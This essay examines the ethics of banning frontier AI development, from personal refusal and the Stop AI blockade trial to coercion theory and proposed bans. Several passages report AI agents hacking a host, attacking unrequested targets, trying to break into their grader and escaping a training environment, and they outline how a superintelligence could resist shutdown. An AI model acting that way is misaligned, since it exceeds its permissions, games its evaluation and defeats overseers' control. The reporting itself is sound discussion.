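# The ethics of banning AI development: personal objection, coercive law and the concentration of power

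## The dispute over stopping AI

Since 2023 a growing number of researchers, campaigners and legislators have asked governments to stop companies from building the most powerful kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). They believe these systems could escape human control and, in the worst case, kill everyone. Other people share the worry but only decline to work on the technology themselves. Opponents of a ban think the danger is smaller or more manageable, or fear the power a state would need to enforce one. The ethical dispute is about whether people who think AI is too dangerous to build may also forbid everyone else to build it, and by what means.

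### What frontier AI is, and why some people fear it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. At the end of 2026 these are large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, which learn from vast amounts of text and can write, program and operate a computer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years such models went from struggling to produce a sensible line of code to doing most of the programming at the largest AI firms. Superintelligence means AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, which no laboratory has built yet.

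Training a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips. A model is a function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicted what came next, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the error. A common estimate is six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations. One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would take more than 9,000 years to do this, while 100,000 of them wired together would take about five weeks. Only a few companies can make such chips, and a building that holds 100,000 of them draws as much electricity as a small city, so many proposals for a ban rely on a compute threshold, a limit on the number of calculations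 that anyone may use to train a model.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Training rewards behaviour that scores well but does not let engineers write a goal into the model, and nobody can reliably tell from the parameters what the model will pursue in unfamiliar circumstances. A system with almost any long-range goal has reason to gather resources and to keep people from switching it off, since both help it reach the goal. If it also plans, persuades and hacks better than people do, they may be unable to stop it, and it could kill them all as a side effect of pursuing its goal.

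Part of this became less hypothetical in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of AI agents (models that act on computers by themselves) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test run by OpenAI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to break into the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That forecast combines the misbehaviour seen in the summer with capability the agents did not yet have, and predicting extinction requires an even larger extrapolation.

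Researchers who do not expect catastrophe dispute different parts of the argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that intelligence is not the same as power, and that people can keep control of AI through slow, ordinary decisions about where to use it and with what safeguards. Amodei grants that the danger is serious but denies that its size is fixed. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects the picture of building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and argues that the odds depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

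Nobody has a method for settling this in advance. Some experts put the chance that AI eventually wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, but Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) rightly cautions that these are individual estimates, not a scientific consensus. In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, sent a letter to the prime minister, who read from it to a parliamentary committee. Byrne (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, but that it is "highly uncertain" whether AI could come to build more capable AI with no human involvement. Much of the fear is about this process, called recursive self-improvement, because it would shorten the time people have to notice and correct a mistake.

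### What "stopping" can mean

A company can stop developing AI voluntarily, but its decision doesn't bind anyone else, and it can resume whenever it likes. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from its closed training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

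A pause is a halt to some AI development that ends at a date or once a condition is met. Companies can agree on one, or governments can impose it. A ban is a legal prohibition on some AI development with no fixed end. A ban in one country covers companies on its territory and perhaps those that want to sell there, while laboratories elsewhere carry on. A global ban would need the agreement of every state able to build frontier AI. These states would also need some way to verify one another's compliance, such as inspections, chip tracking and intelligence gathering. MIRI published a draft of such an agreement in November 2025.

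Most proposals in the dispute would prohibit superintelligence or the steps thought to lead to it. Hardly anyone wants to prohibit all AI, so a person can support a ban and use a chatbot every day without contradiction.

### From a six-month pause to two bills

The demand reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not do so quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No leading laboratory stopped. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to display the failures that researchers would have studied during the pause. He compares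 it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he says this objection no longer applies, and he now believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

In October 2025 FLI organised a much shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The target had moved from the next model to a system that did not exist, and two conditions had replaced a fixed time limit. Without a fixed end, this is a ban, though one that could be lifted, and much depends on who would decide whether scientists agree and the public consents.

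Legislators took up the demand the following year. On 8 September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that bills in both the United States and the United Kingdom would ban superintelligent AI. The British bill came from the MP Alex Sobel. More than 70 members of the two houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, but the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI and set up a federal agency for AI, but Congress has not passed it (The News International, 2026, *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban superintelligent AI, create federal AI agency*).

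Campaigners ask for different things. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to prohibit superintelligence now rather than wait for "another warning shot". *Statement*, by FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre (2026), called for measures that any country could adopt alone: licences before development and before release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, exclusion of unsafe companies from the market, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement.

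### Where governments and laboratories stand

Neither the US nor the UK government supports a ban. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A week later he brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia together to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text that Trump called "morally binding". It sets out four levels of checks on the companies, among them assessment by outsiders and supervision by independent boards. It leaves the companies to police themselves and refers only vaguely to future laws.

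The accord's title can mislead because, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order on the same day to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage. In a federal document, "Super Intelligence" may therefore refer to an ordinary chatbot.

The British government wants international rules on AI, but not a ban. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) commits the UK to seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency, based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. The proposed guardrails include prompt incident reporting and independent expert checks on developers. Twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway had already adopted a declaration on human control in September, as Aguirre notes. China's president, Xi Jinping, has also spoken of AI remaining under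 human control, Stanisland Magazine reports, while a spokesman for his foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The White House has since taken steps towards an incident hotline with Beijing. There is wide agreement that humans should keep control of AI, but little agreement on whether this requires anyone to stop developing it.

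The laboratories have moved towards slowing down, and at least two of them want rules that would bind their competitors. Amodei's September plan has three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access like that of an employee. Companies in democracies would agree, with government help, on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would seek terms with authoritarian ones. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting. In a November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think AI could not be built safely. The same essay proposes legislation including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.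 Amodei and FLI are closer on recursive self-improvement than the words "pace" and "halt" suggest.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than have people lose control of their own future to it. Constantin points out that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

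Critics doubt that the companies should be drafting the rules at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's company is winning the race he proposes to slow. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but he objects to who holds the power to set the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects instead that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The missing argument matters because Amodei's case against a ban rests partly on the claim that safe development is possible. Both Amodei and OpenAI's leaders have said they would refuse to build superintelligence under some conditions. Supporters of a ban want someone other than the builders to judge whether those conditions hold, and want that judgment to bind everyone.

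### A ladder of acts

People who object to AI can act on their objection in very different ways. The table lists six, ordered roughly by how serious most people consider them.

| Act | Example | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Not using AI | Writing one's own reports at work | The abstainer, in time and perhaps in career |
| Refusing to build it (conscientious refusal) | Resigning from a laboratory | The refuser, in pay and prospects; the employer, who must find a replacement |
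| Criticising it | Publishing an article against a company's plans | The critic, in time and standing; the company, in reputation |
| Campaigning for a law | Petitioning for a ban | The campaigner, in time and money; if the law passes, developers, investors and everyone who would have benefited |
| Breaking the law peacefully (civil disobedience) | Blocking a laboratory's entrance and accepting arrest | The protester, in fines or jail; people who cannot get to work |
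| Violence | Attacking a researcher or setting fire to a data centre | The victims and bystanders; the attacker, if caught |

An objection that demands little of the objector can affect other people more than one that demands a lot. A protester who blocks a laboratory's door may get a criminal record, while the laboratory loses a morning. Signing a petition for a ban takes a minute, but if the petition succeeds, the ban closes a line of work to people around the world, most of whom had no say. The loss could be grave. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, every year of delay will harm people, though nobody will be able to identify them.

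Building frontier AI also puts other people at risk. A laboratory that trains a system it may not be able to control exposes everyone to a chance of harm, including people who never use AI and people who quit their jobs to avoid taking part in it. Philosophers call this risk imposition, whether or not the harm occurs. Refusing to take part protects a person's conscience but does not remove the risk to them, so many people who begin by refusing go on to ask for a law.

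### The two questions

People disagree about whether banning AI development is morally different from refusing to work on it. An engineer who resigns leaves her colleagues free to continue, whereas a ban coerces them into stopping with a credible threat of penalty or force. On one view, anyone who asks for a ban shares responsibility for that threat, and so needs a much stronger justification than the engineer does. On the opposite view, a ban on AI would be nothing unusual, since states routinely forbid dangerous activities and citizens do no wrong by asking them to.

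Supporters and opponents of a global ban on AI development disagree about whether enforcing it would create the danger that supporters want to avert. Many supporters fear that a few companies, or a machine, could impose their will on everyone else with little check. A worldwide ban would need authorities able to inspect data centres in every country and punish states that refuse. Opponents suspect that such authorities would amount to a world government, or grow into one, and that nobody could later undo it. Supporters answer that states have agreed to intrusive inspections before, for nuclear materials and chemical weapons, and are still sovereign.

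"Opposition" in this dispute can mean opposition to AI or to the ban, and the moral questions apply to both. Someone who resists a ban must justify leaving other people exposed to the risk, just as its supporters must justify the coercion. One person can also oppose both. A researcher may refuse on principle to build frontier AI and still vote against a ban because she trusts its enforcers even less than she trusts the laboratories.

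## Refusal, protest and civil disobedience

Philosophers developed most of their ideas about conscientious refusal by thinking about soldiers. The standard account is in *A Theory of Justice*, which the American philosopher John Rawls published in 1971, while the United States was conscripting men for the Vietnam War. Rawls defines conscientious refusal as failing to comply, on grounds of conscience, with a more or less direct legal order, such as a call-up. The refuser need not try to persuade anyone. Rawls mentions Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse to salute the flag, and who ask only to stay out of the ceremony.

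Rawls defines civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or government policy. People who commit it appeal to principles of justice that they think the majority already accepts, and they show respect for law in general by acting openly and accepting the penalty. They may break a law they don't object to, for example by trespassing to protest against a war. The definition excludes violence such as the 2026 attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

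An engineer who resigns from an AI laboratory doesn't quite fit Rawls's definition of refusal, because no law orders her to build AI. People in the AI dispute use the term more broadly, for declining to take part in something one judges wrong. Her refusal is easier to justify than the soldier's because the state claims a right to his service, while the laboratory has no right to hers beyond any notice her contract requires. She also threatens nobody, and if she is mistaken about the danger, she bears most of the consequences herself. But an engineer who walks out halfway through containing a security breach that only she understands may do serious harm by leaving.

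### Where withdrawal turns into pressure

Employees who resign together, or threaten to, can force changes that one person cannot, and they can remove a restraint on a laboratory as well as impose one. In 2018 about a dozen employees left Google, and thousands signed a letter, over Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage with AI. Google did not renew the contract, though the military carried on with other suppliers. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days. By threatening only to withdraw their own labour, the employees had overturned a decision of the body responsible for holding the company to its mission.

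Whether this counts as coercion depends on what the other side is entitled to. Alan Wertheimer, in *Coercion* (1987), argues that a proposal coerces someone when refusing it would leave them worse off than they have a right to be. A company has no right to keep its staff, so on this test a threat to resign pressures the company but does not coerce it. The same is largely true of a union that strikes to end a project, although strikers mean to keep their jobs, and labour law protects strikes over pay more clearly than strikes over what a company makes. Lawful and peaceful action can still hurt outsiders. Joseph Raz points out in *The Authority of Law* (1979) that a strike by ambulance drivers may do more damage than many acts of violence. A strike that took down an AI service hospitals relied on would raise the same problem.

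A supplier can have more power than any union. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. If it refused to sell to anyone who supplied frontier laboratories, it would eventually cut off the industry's supply of new chips worldwide, without a vote or any means of appeal. American antitrust law generally allows a single firm to refuse to sell its own goods, though it treats an agreement among competitors to boycott a customer differently. But ASML's refusal would be close to a private ban. Anyone who refuses and cannot be replaced makes the decision for everyone, and so owes other people the kind of reasons that a legislature would owe them.

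Protesters who chain an office door shut obstruct people who are entitled to go in, rather than withholding something of their own. For Rawls, interfering with other people's civil liberties tends to obscure the character of civil disobedience as an appeal to them. A laboratory loses much less from an hour at a locked door than from losing its chips. But the protest interferes with the laboratory's right to use its door, whereas ASML would not violate the laboratory's rights by refusing to supply its chipmaking machines.

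### Resignations and the replaceability argument

Several prominent researchers have left AI laboratories over safety. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly over how to develop AI safely, and founded Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI dropped them and let former employees keep their shares. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, left in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny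 products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic.

None of these departures stopped a laboratory from building more powerful models. Kokotajlo's led OpenAI to change its contracts, Hinton's brought the subject to a wide audience, and Amodei's added a competitor.

According to the replaceability argument, one person's refusal to work at a laboratory will probably change little, because the laboratory will hire somebody else. Bernard Williams gave the classic version in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, a chemist who needs work, can have a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research more zealously. If only consequences matter, George should apparently take the job. By the same reasoning, a careful engineer should stay at an AI laboratory,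 because her successor may be less careful.

How far a departure is replaceable is partly an economic question. When one qualified person leaves the field for good, employers bid up pay a little to fill the gap. Higher pay draws in some new people and leads employers to hire slightly fewer. In the simplest model of a labour market, total employment falls by

D / (D + S)

of a person, where D is the percentage by which employers cut hiring when pay rises by one per cent, and S is the percentage by which the supply of qualified people grows. If both are 1, the field loses half a person. If skills are so scarce that S is only 0.25, it loses 0.8. But if laboratories will pay almost anything, D is close to zero and so is the loss. Frontier laboratories have large budgets and compete for few experienced researchers, so D and S are probably both low, and the result could fall almost anywhere. The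 replacement may not even be human, now that AI does most of the laboratories' programming, which weakens the bargaining position of ordinary programmers in particular.

Even a tiny effect could matter if the stakes are as high as the refusers believe. Suppose one person's departure lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives in expectation. But the same calculation supports staying if she would have lowered the risk by as much from inside. Nobody can estimate such small effects well enough to tell whether leaving or staying would save more lives.

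Williams argued that this calculation leaves out the special responsibility people have for what they themselves do, and that asking George to treat his deepest convictions as one more quantity in the sum attacks his integrity. Critics answer that George is keeping his conscience clear by letting other people be harmed. That seems right if the zealous chemist would cause more deaths and George could prevent them, but a person who takes a job in order to do it less well than her employer wants will struggle to keep that up for long.

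The reply from complicity rests on taking part in a collective act, rather than on George's sense of himself. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden, which involved so many aircraft that no single crew made a noticeable difference. Kutz holds that each airman was still answerable for the raid because each intentionally took part in it with the others. On this view, an engineer who helps to train a dangerous model shares responsibility for it even if the laboratory could have replaced her in a week. The position of a safety researcher at the same laboratory is less clear, because she intends to make the model less dangerous but her work may also allow the company to release it.

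A resignation can also give outsiders evidence about a laboratory they cannot see into, because it shows that someone who knows the place well gave up a great deal to leave. People took Kokotajlo's warning seriously because he had been prepared to lose so much money. That evidence remains even if a successor takes over his work. Outsiders have to hear about the resignation, though, and a person who resigns in order to be heard is protesting as well as refusing.

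Some people use the replaceability argument to defend taking the job, but it also gives those who already think the work is too dangerous a reason to ask for a ban. If no single departure changes anything because someone else always steps in, a rule that binds everyone may be the only thing that can.

### Hunger strikes and the blockade of OpenAI

In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, he demanded that Amodei meet him, acknowledge that AI could destroy humanity and call for an end to its development. Amodei did not respond, and Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because his body "was beginning to shut down". Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in the same month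 and also stopped without getting the commitment they wanted.

A hunger strike obstructs nobody, and the striker suffers the physical harm. It still pressures its target, who must either give in or appear partly to blame if the striker dies. Amodei had no duty to let a stranger's willingness to starve decide his company's policy. Such a duty would have allowed people with the opposite demand to use the same method.

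Reichstadter also belonged to Stop AI, a small group from Oakland, California, that wants a permanent international ban and has blocked the doors of AI offices since 2024. In its best-known blockade, on 22 February 2025, protesters chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026) gives the prosecution's version of what followed. OpenAI called the police, who told the group that it was on private property and could continue if it moved a few feet to the public pavement. Several people refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain.

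KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* notes that it was a Saturday and the offices were closed. Three of the protesters faced charges: Reichstadter, group co-founder Sam Kirchner, and Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at a city college for more than 40 years. They readily admitted the blockade and said they wanted a trial to draw attention to their cause. In November 2025 their defence team had Altman served with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre, but a court quashed it the following month.

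Stop AI announced that Kirchner had assaulted a fellow member and that it feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. OpenAI locked down its offices over threats that authorities attributed to him. He left the group and disappeared, and no attack on the company followed. In early December, police arrested Reichstadter again for allegedly breaking a court order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

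Kaufmyn was the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. In California, defendants must show that they acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative, created no greater danger than they averted and did not substantially contribute to the emergency. They must also show that they believed the act was necessary and that a reasonable person would have believed the same. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley and a prominent critic of uncontrolled AI development, testified as an expert witness for the defence.

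In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli report on the case, says the jury convicted her because it did not accept that her fears justified breaking the law. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She also received fines and fees, which she could work off through 128 hours of community service. Mishaan said that the judge had dismissed the count of interfering with a business on free-speech grounds. Kaufmyn began her jail term on 14 August. International Business Times UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026)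 describes her as the first person believed to have gone to jail for a protest against AI.

Others have followed Stop AI's example. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours the same week before police removed them.

### Was the blockade justified?

The protesters justified the blockade in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Kirchner, speaking through a bullhorn, invited onlookers to join an "act of civil disobedience", while Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives. Civil disobedience is a way of addressing the public, so a blockade can succeed even if it stops no work. The protesters chose a day when the offices were closed, which spared the employees but made the blockade a poor case for the necessity defence. An act is necessary only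 if it helps to prevent the harm, and padlocking an empty building would not delay superintelligence.

It does better as civil disobedience, though it still has trouble with Rawls's three conditions. The protest must concern a substantial and clear injustice. The protesters must normally have tried legal means in good faith and failed. They must also take account of other groups with equally good claims, since the legal order might not survive if all of them broke the law at once. The last condition is the easiest to meet here, because a group that could gather about 20 people for a press conference was no threat to the legal order.

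Rawls thought civil disobedience should address injustices that are plain to see, such as denial of the vote. He was wary of it over economic policy because people need theory and statistics to judge whether such a policy is unjust, and reasonable people disagree. Judging the danger from AI depends on forecasts that experts dispute, so the case looks more like economic policy than like denial of the vote. Supporters of the protests reply that the injustice is already visible, since companies are exposing everyone, without their consent, to a risk that the companies' own leaders acknowledge. At a press conference before the trial, David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, said that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". His comparison assumes that the danger is real, which is the point in dispute.

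Protesters still had plenty of legal means to try in February 2025. The open statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence was still eight months away, and the American and British bills came only in 2026. New routes have opened since the trial. Nagle (2026) reports in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* that four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in November. Rawls allows that some cases are so extreme that people need not exhaust legal means first. Kaufmyn would have counted hers among them, since she told reporters in November 2025 that there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. An ordinary campaign could well be too slow on that timetable. But anyone who is frightened enough can claim the exception, so it needs some test other than the protester's own conviction.

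Raz is stricter than Rawls. He denies that people in a liberal state have a general right to civil disobedience, because they already have a right to take part in politics lawfully, but he accepts that a particular act can still be right. The police offer of a place on the pavement illustrates his point, since Kaufmyn could have said everything she wanted to from there. But she would probably have had far less attention, and no jury would have heard Russell's evidence. Whether attention justifies a trespass depends on how much harm the trespass does, and on a Saturday it did very little. The blockade was a minor wrong with a serious purpose, and Kaufmyn had said in advance that she would accept the penalty, a week in jail.

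### Refusing to build AI without wanting it stopped

Kimberley Brownlee, in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012), challenges the usual ranking of refusal above disobedience. Rawls and many judges treat the private objector gently because she keeps to herself, but Brownlee thinks civil disobedience is better evidence of sincerity. Someone who sincerely believes that a practice is seriously wrong judges other people's part in it as well as her own, does not evade the consequences of her belief, and is willing to explain it to others. The protester does all of this in public, whereas someone who quietly refuses to take part may not have done any of it.

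Brownlee's argument fits some refusals better than others. A pacifist can refuse to serve because he believes he must not kill, without believing he must stop others from fighting. The Swiss Anabaptists who wrote the Schleitheim Confession in 1527 believed that God had ordained the sword for worldly rulers but forbidden it to true Christians, so they could refuse to bear arms without objecting when rulers did. In the Second World War, many American objectors did other work instead, and 36 of them volunteered for a starvation experiment at the University of Minnesota. They accepted a duty to the people bearing the burden of the war but did not try to stop it.

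A woman who declines a lift from a drunk driver has dealt with her concern if she was worried only about her own safety. If she was worried that he might kill a pedestrian, she still has reason to take his keys or call the police, because the pedestrian is in the same danger whether or not she is in the car. Most people would think badly of her if she went home satisfied that she had not taken part.

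An engineer who leaves a laboratory because its work may kill people who never agreed to the risk is in the witness's position, since those people are still in danger after she leaves. Kaufmyn made the same appeal when she asked reporters to imagine believing what she believed and then asked, "what would you do?" An engineer who objects only to her own part in the work, for example because she thinks it wrong for her to help make a machine that imitates a person, is closer to the Anabaptists and can stop at refusal.

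Even the engineer who fears for third parties need not support a ban. She may think a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe is enough reason to stay out of the project, but too uncertain to justify compelling colleagues who put the chance near zero. People often hold themselves to a stricter standard than they would impose on others. This argument weakens as her estimate rises, and at 20 per cent it is hard to take seriously. She may also think that the available ways of stopping the project are worse than the project, just as a police chase through a crowded town can kill more people than the drunk driver would have. In both cases she can consistently want the work to stop and still vote against a particular law. But her reason for resigning counts in favour of the law, so she needs a further argument against it.

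Conversely, a researcher can campaign for a ban while still working at a laboratory until the ban passes, as a factory owner might lobby for pollution limits while competing under the existing rules. If the laboratory could replace her without loss, her staying does not increase the danger. Kutz would say she still shares responsibility for what the laboratory builds in the meantime.

After her conviction, Kaufmyn said that Stop AI was shifting its focus from company executives to San Francisco's City Hall, because the legislators there are "the ones that need to stop those companies". The city's supervisors have no authority over laboratories in Texas or China.

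## Whether calling for a ban is a use of force

Legislators can send people to prison for building AI, which a resigning engineer or a protester cannot do. Some opponents of a ban say that anyone who asks legislators to use this power is indirectly calling for violence. The charge is awkward for supporters of a ban who refused to build AI because they did not want to harm anyone. Whether it is fair depends partly on what coercion is and partly on what citizens may ask a state to do for them.

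### How a law coerces without force

Most recent work on the subject starts from "Coercion", an essay that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Nozick set out the conditions under which one party, P, coerces another, Q, into not doing some act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives them in simplified form:

- P wants to keep Q from choosing the act.
- P tells Q that if Q does it, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive to Q than not doing it.
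- Q finds this credible.
- Q does not do the act, partly to make that consequence less likely.

Suppose a parliament sets a ten-year prison sentence for anyone who trains a model above a compute threshold. If a laboratory director cancels her next training run because she believes the threat, parliament has coerced her, even though no one has used physical force against her. On Nozick's account, parliament has not coerced a director who had already decided to cancel, because the threat played no part in his decision. It also has not coerced a director who trains the model anyway, even if the police later arrest him.

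That last result seems odd to many philosophers. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, argues that Nozick and his followers pay too much attention to pressure on the victim's will. Anderson focuses instead on the coercer's power to enforce decisions about what other people do, through threats or physical restraint. On this account, a standing criminal law can count as coercive even if nobody can name an act it prevented. The account fits a ban better, since a successful ban would keep most companies from ever planning a superintelligence.

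A person can also be unfree without being coerced. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout on Nozick, gives the example of a man who does not know that the police will catch him if he robs a bank. He is not free to rob it, but nobody has coerced him. A ban coerces developers because the government announces it. If the government instead secretly sabotaged training runs, developers would be unfree but not coerced.

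None of this settles whether a coercive law is wrong. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* distinguishes moralised accounts, on which only an illegitimate threat can coerce, from non-moralised ones. Wertheimer's test is moralised, because it depends on what people have a right to. If nobody has a right to build superintelligence, a ban coerces nobody by that test, and people who call it coercive have assumed that it is unjust. On a non-moralised account, a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces just as a robber does. The non-moralised usage is more helpful here, because both sides can agree that a ban coerces and then argue about whether it is justified.

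Supporters of a ban have to be willing to defend imprisoning people who break it, even if, as some of them say, a good ban would hardly ever need force. Several philosophers hold that it is wrong to threaten whatever it would be wrong to carry out, a position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the inheritance view. On this view, if it would be unjust to jail a researcher for training a model, it is also unjust to threaten her with jail, even if she complies. Nuclear deterrence is a difficult case for the view, because some people think a country may threaten retaliation that it would be wrong to carry out. But a parliament could not maintain a ban for long with threats it did not intend to carry out, because sooner or later somebody would test them.

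### An argument against asking for a ban

An opponent can turn the point about coercion into an argument against the campaigners themselves:

1. A ban works by threatening people.
2. What a person may not do to others, he may not ask the state to do for him.
3. Building AI is not itself an attack on anyone.
4. So advocating a ban is wrong in a way that personally refusing to build AI is not.

The second premise draws on Michael Huemer's *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013). Huemer, an American philosopher and anarchist, denies that governments have any special moral status. In an essay that condenses the book, Huemer (2013) describes Sam, who has several very poor nephews and nieces. Sam demands money from his neighbours for a charity that helps them, and he cages anyone who refuses. Almost everybody condemns Sam, including people who support taxes to help the poor. Huemer argues that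 a social contract can't entitle a government to do what Sam may not, because he himself never agreed to one. He argues that a majority vote can't either, because five of your friends may not rob you even if they outvote three who object. By the same reasoning, a woman who fears AI may not threaten to lock up the programmer next door, so she may not ask the police to do it either.

Philosophers have disputed even the first premise. Huemer grants that states usually punish with fines and lost licences, but says that a person can ignore each of these until the state makes "a threat that the violator literally cannot defy". In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Huemer's Problem of Political Authority* (2013), the political philosopher Christopher Morris doubts that every law needs such a threat behind it. People obey most laws for other reasons, and a legal system survives if some drivers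 never pay their parking fines.

One version of this objection fits AI well. Some laboratory leaders say they would accept limits that also bound their rivals, and a ban would give them assurance more than it would threaten them. The economist Thomas Schelling made the same point in 1973 about ice hockey players, who went without helmets to keep up with the others but would have welcomed a rule that made everyone wear one. But that assurance depends on the threat to people who would otherwise break the rule. A city can tolerate unpaid parking fines, whereas a single secret training run might defeat the purpose of a ban. The first premise is therefore true of the people a ban is meant for, who would not stop willingly.

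Most philosophers would reject the second premise. Immanuel Kant held that people who enforce their own view of their rights lack a common judge whose verdict binds them all, and that a state supplies one. Nearly everyone thinks this way about punishment. A woman may not keep a burglar in her cellar for two years, but she may ask a court to imprison him. Sam's neighbours can complain about more than the money, since no published rule set what they owed and they could appeal only to Sam. Huemer replies that no procedure, however fair, removes a person's right against coercion.

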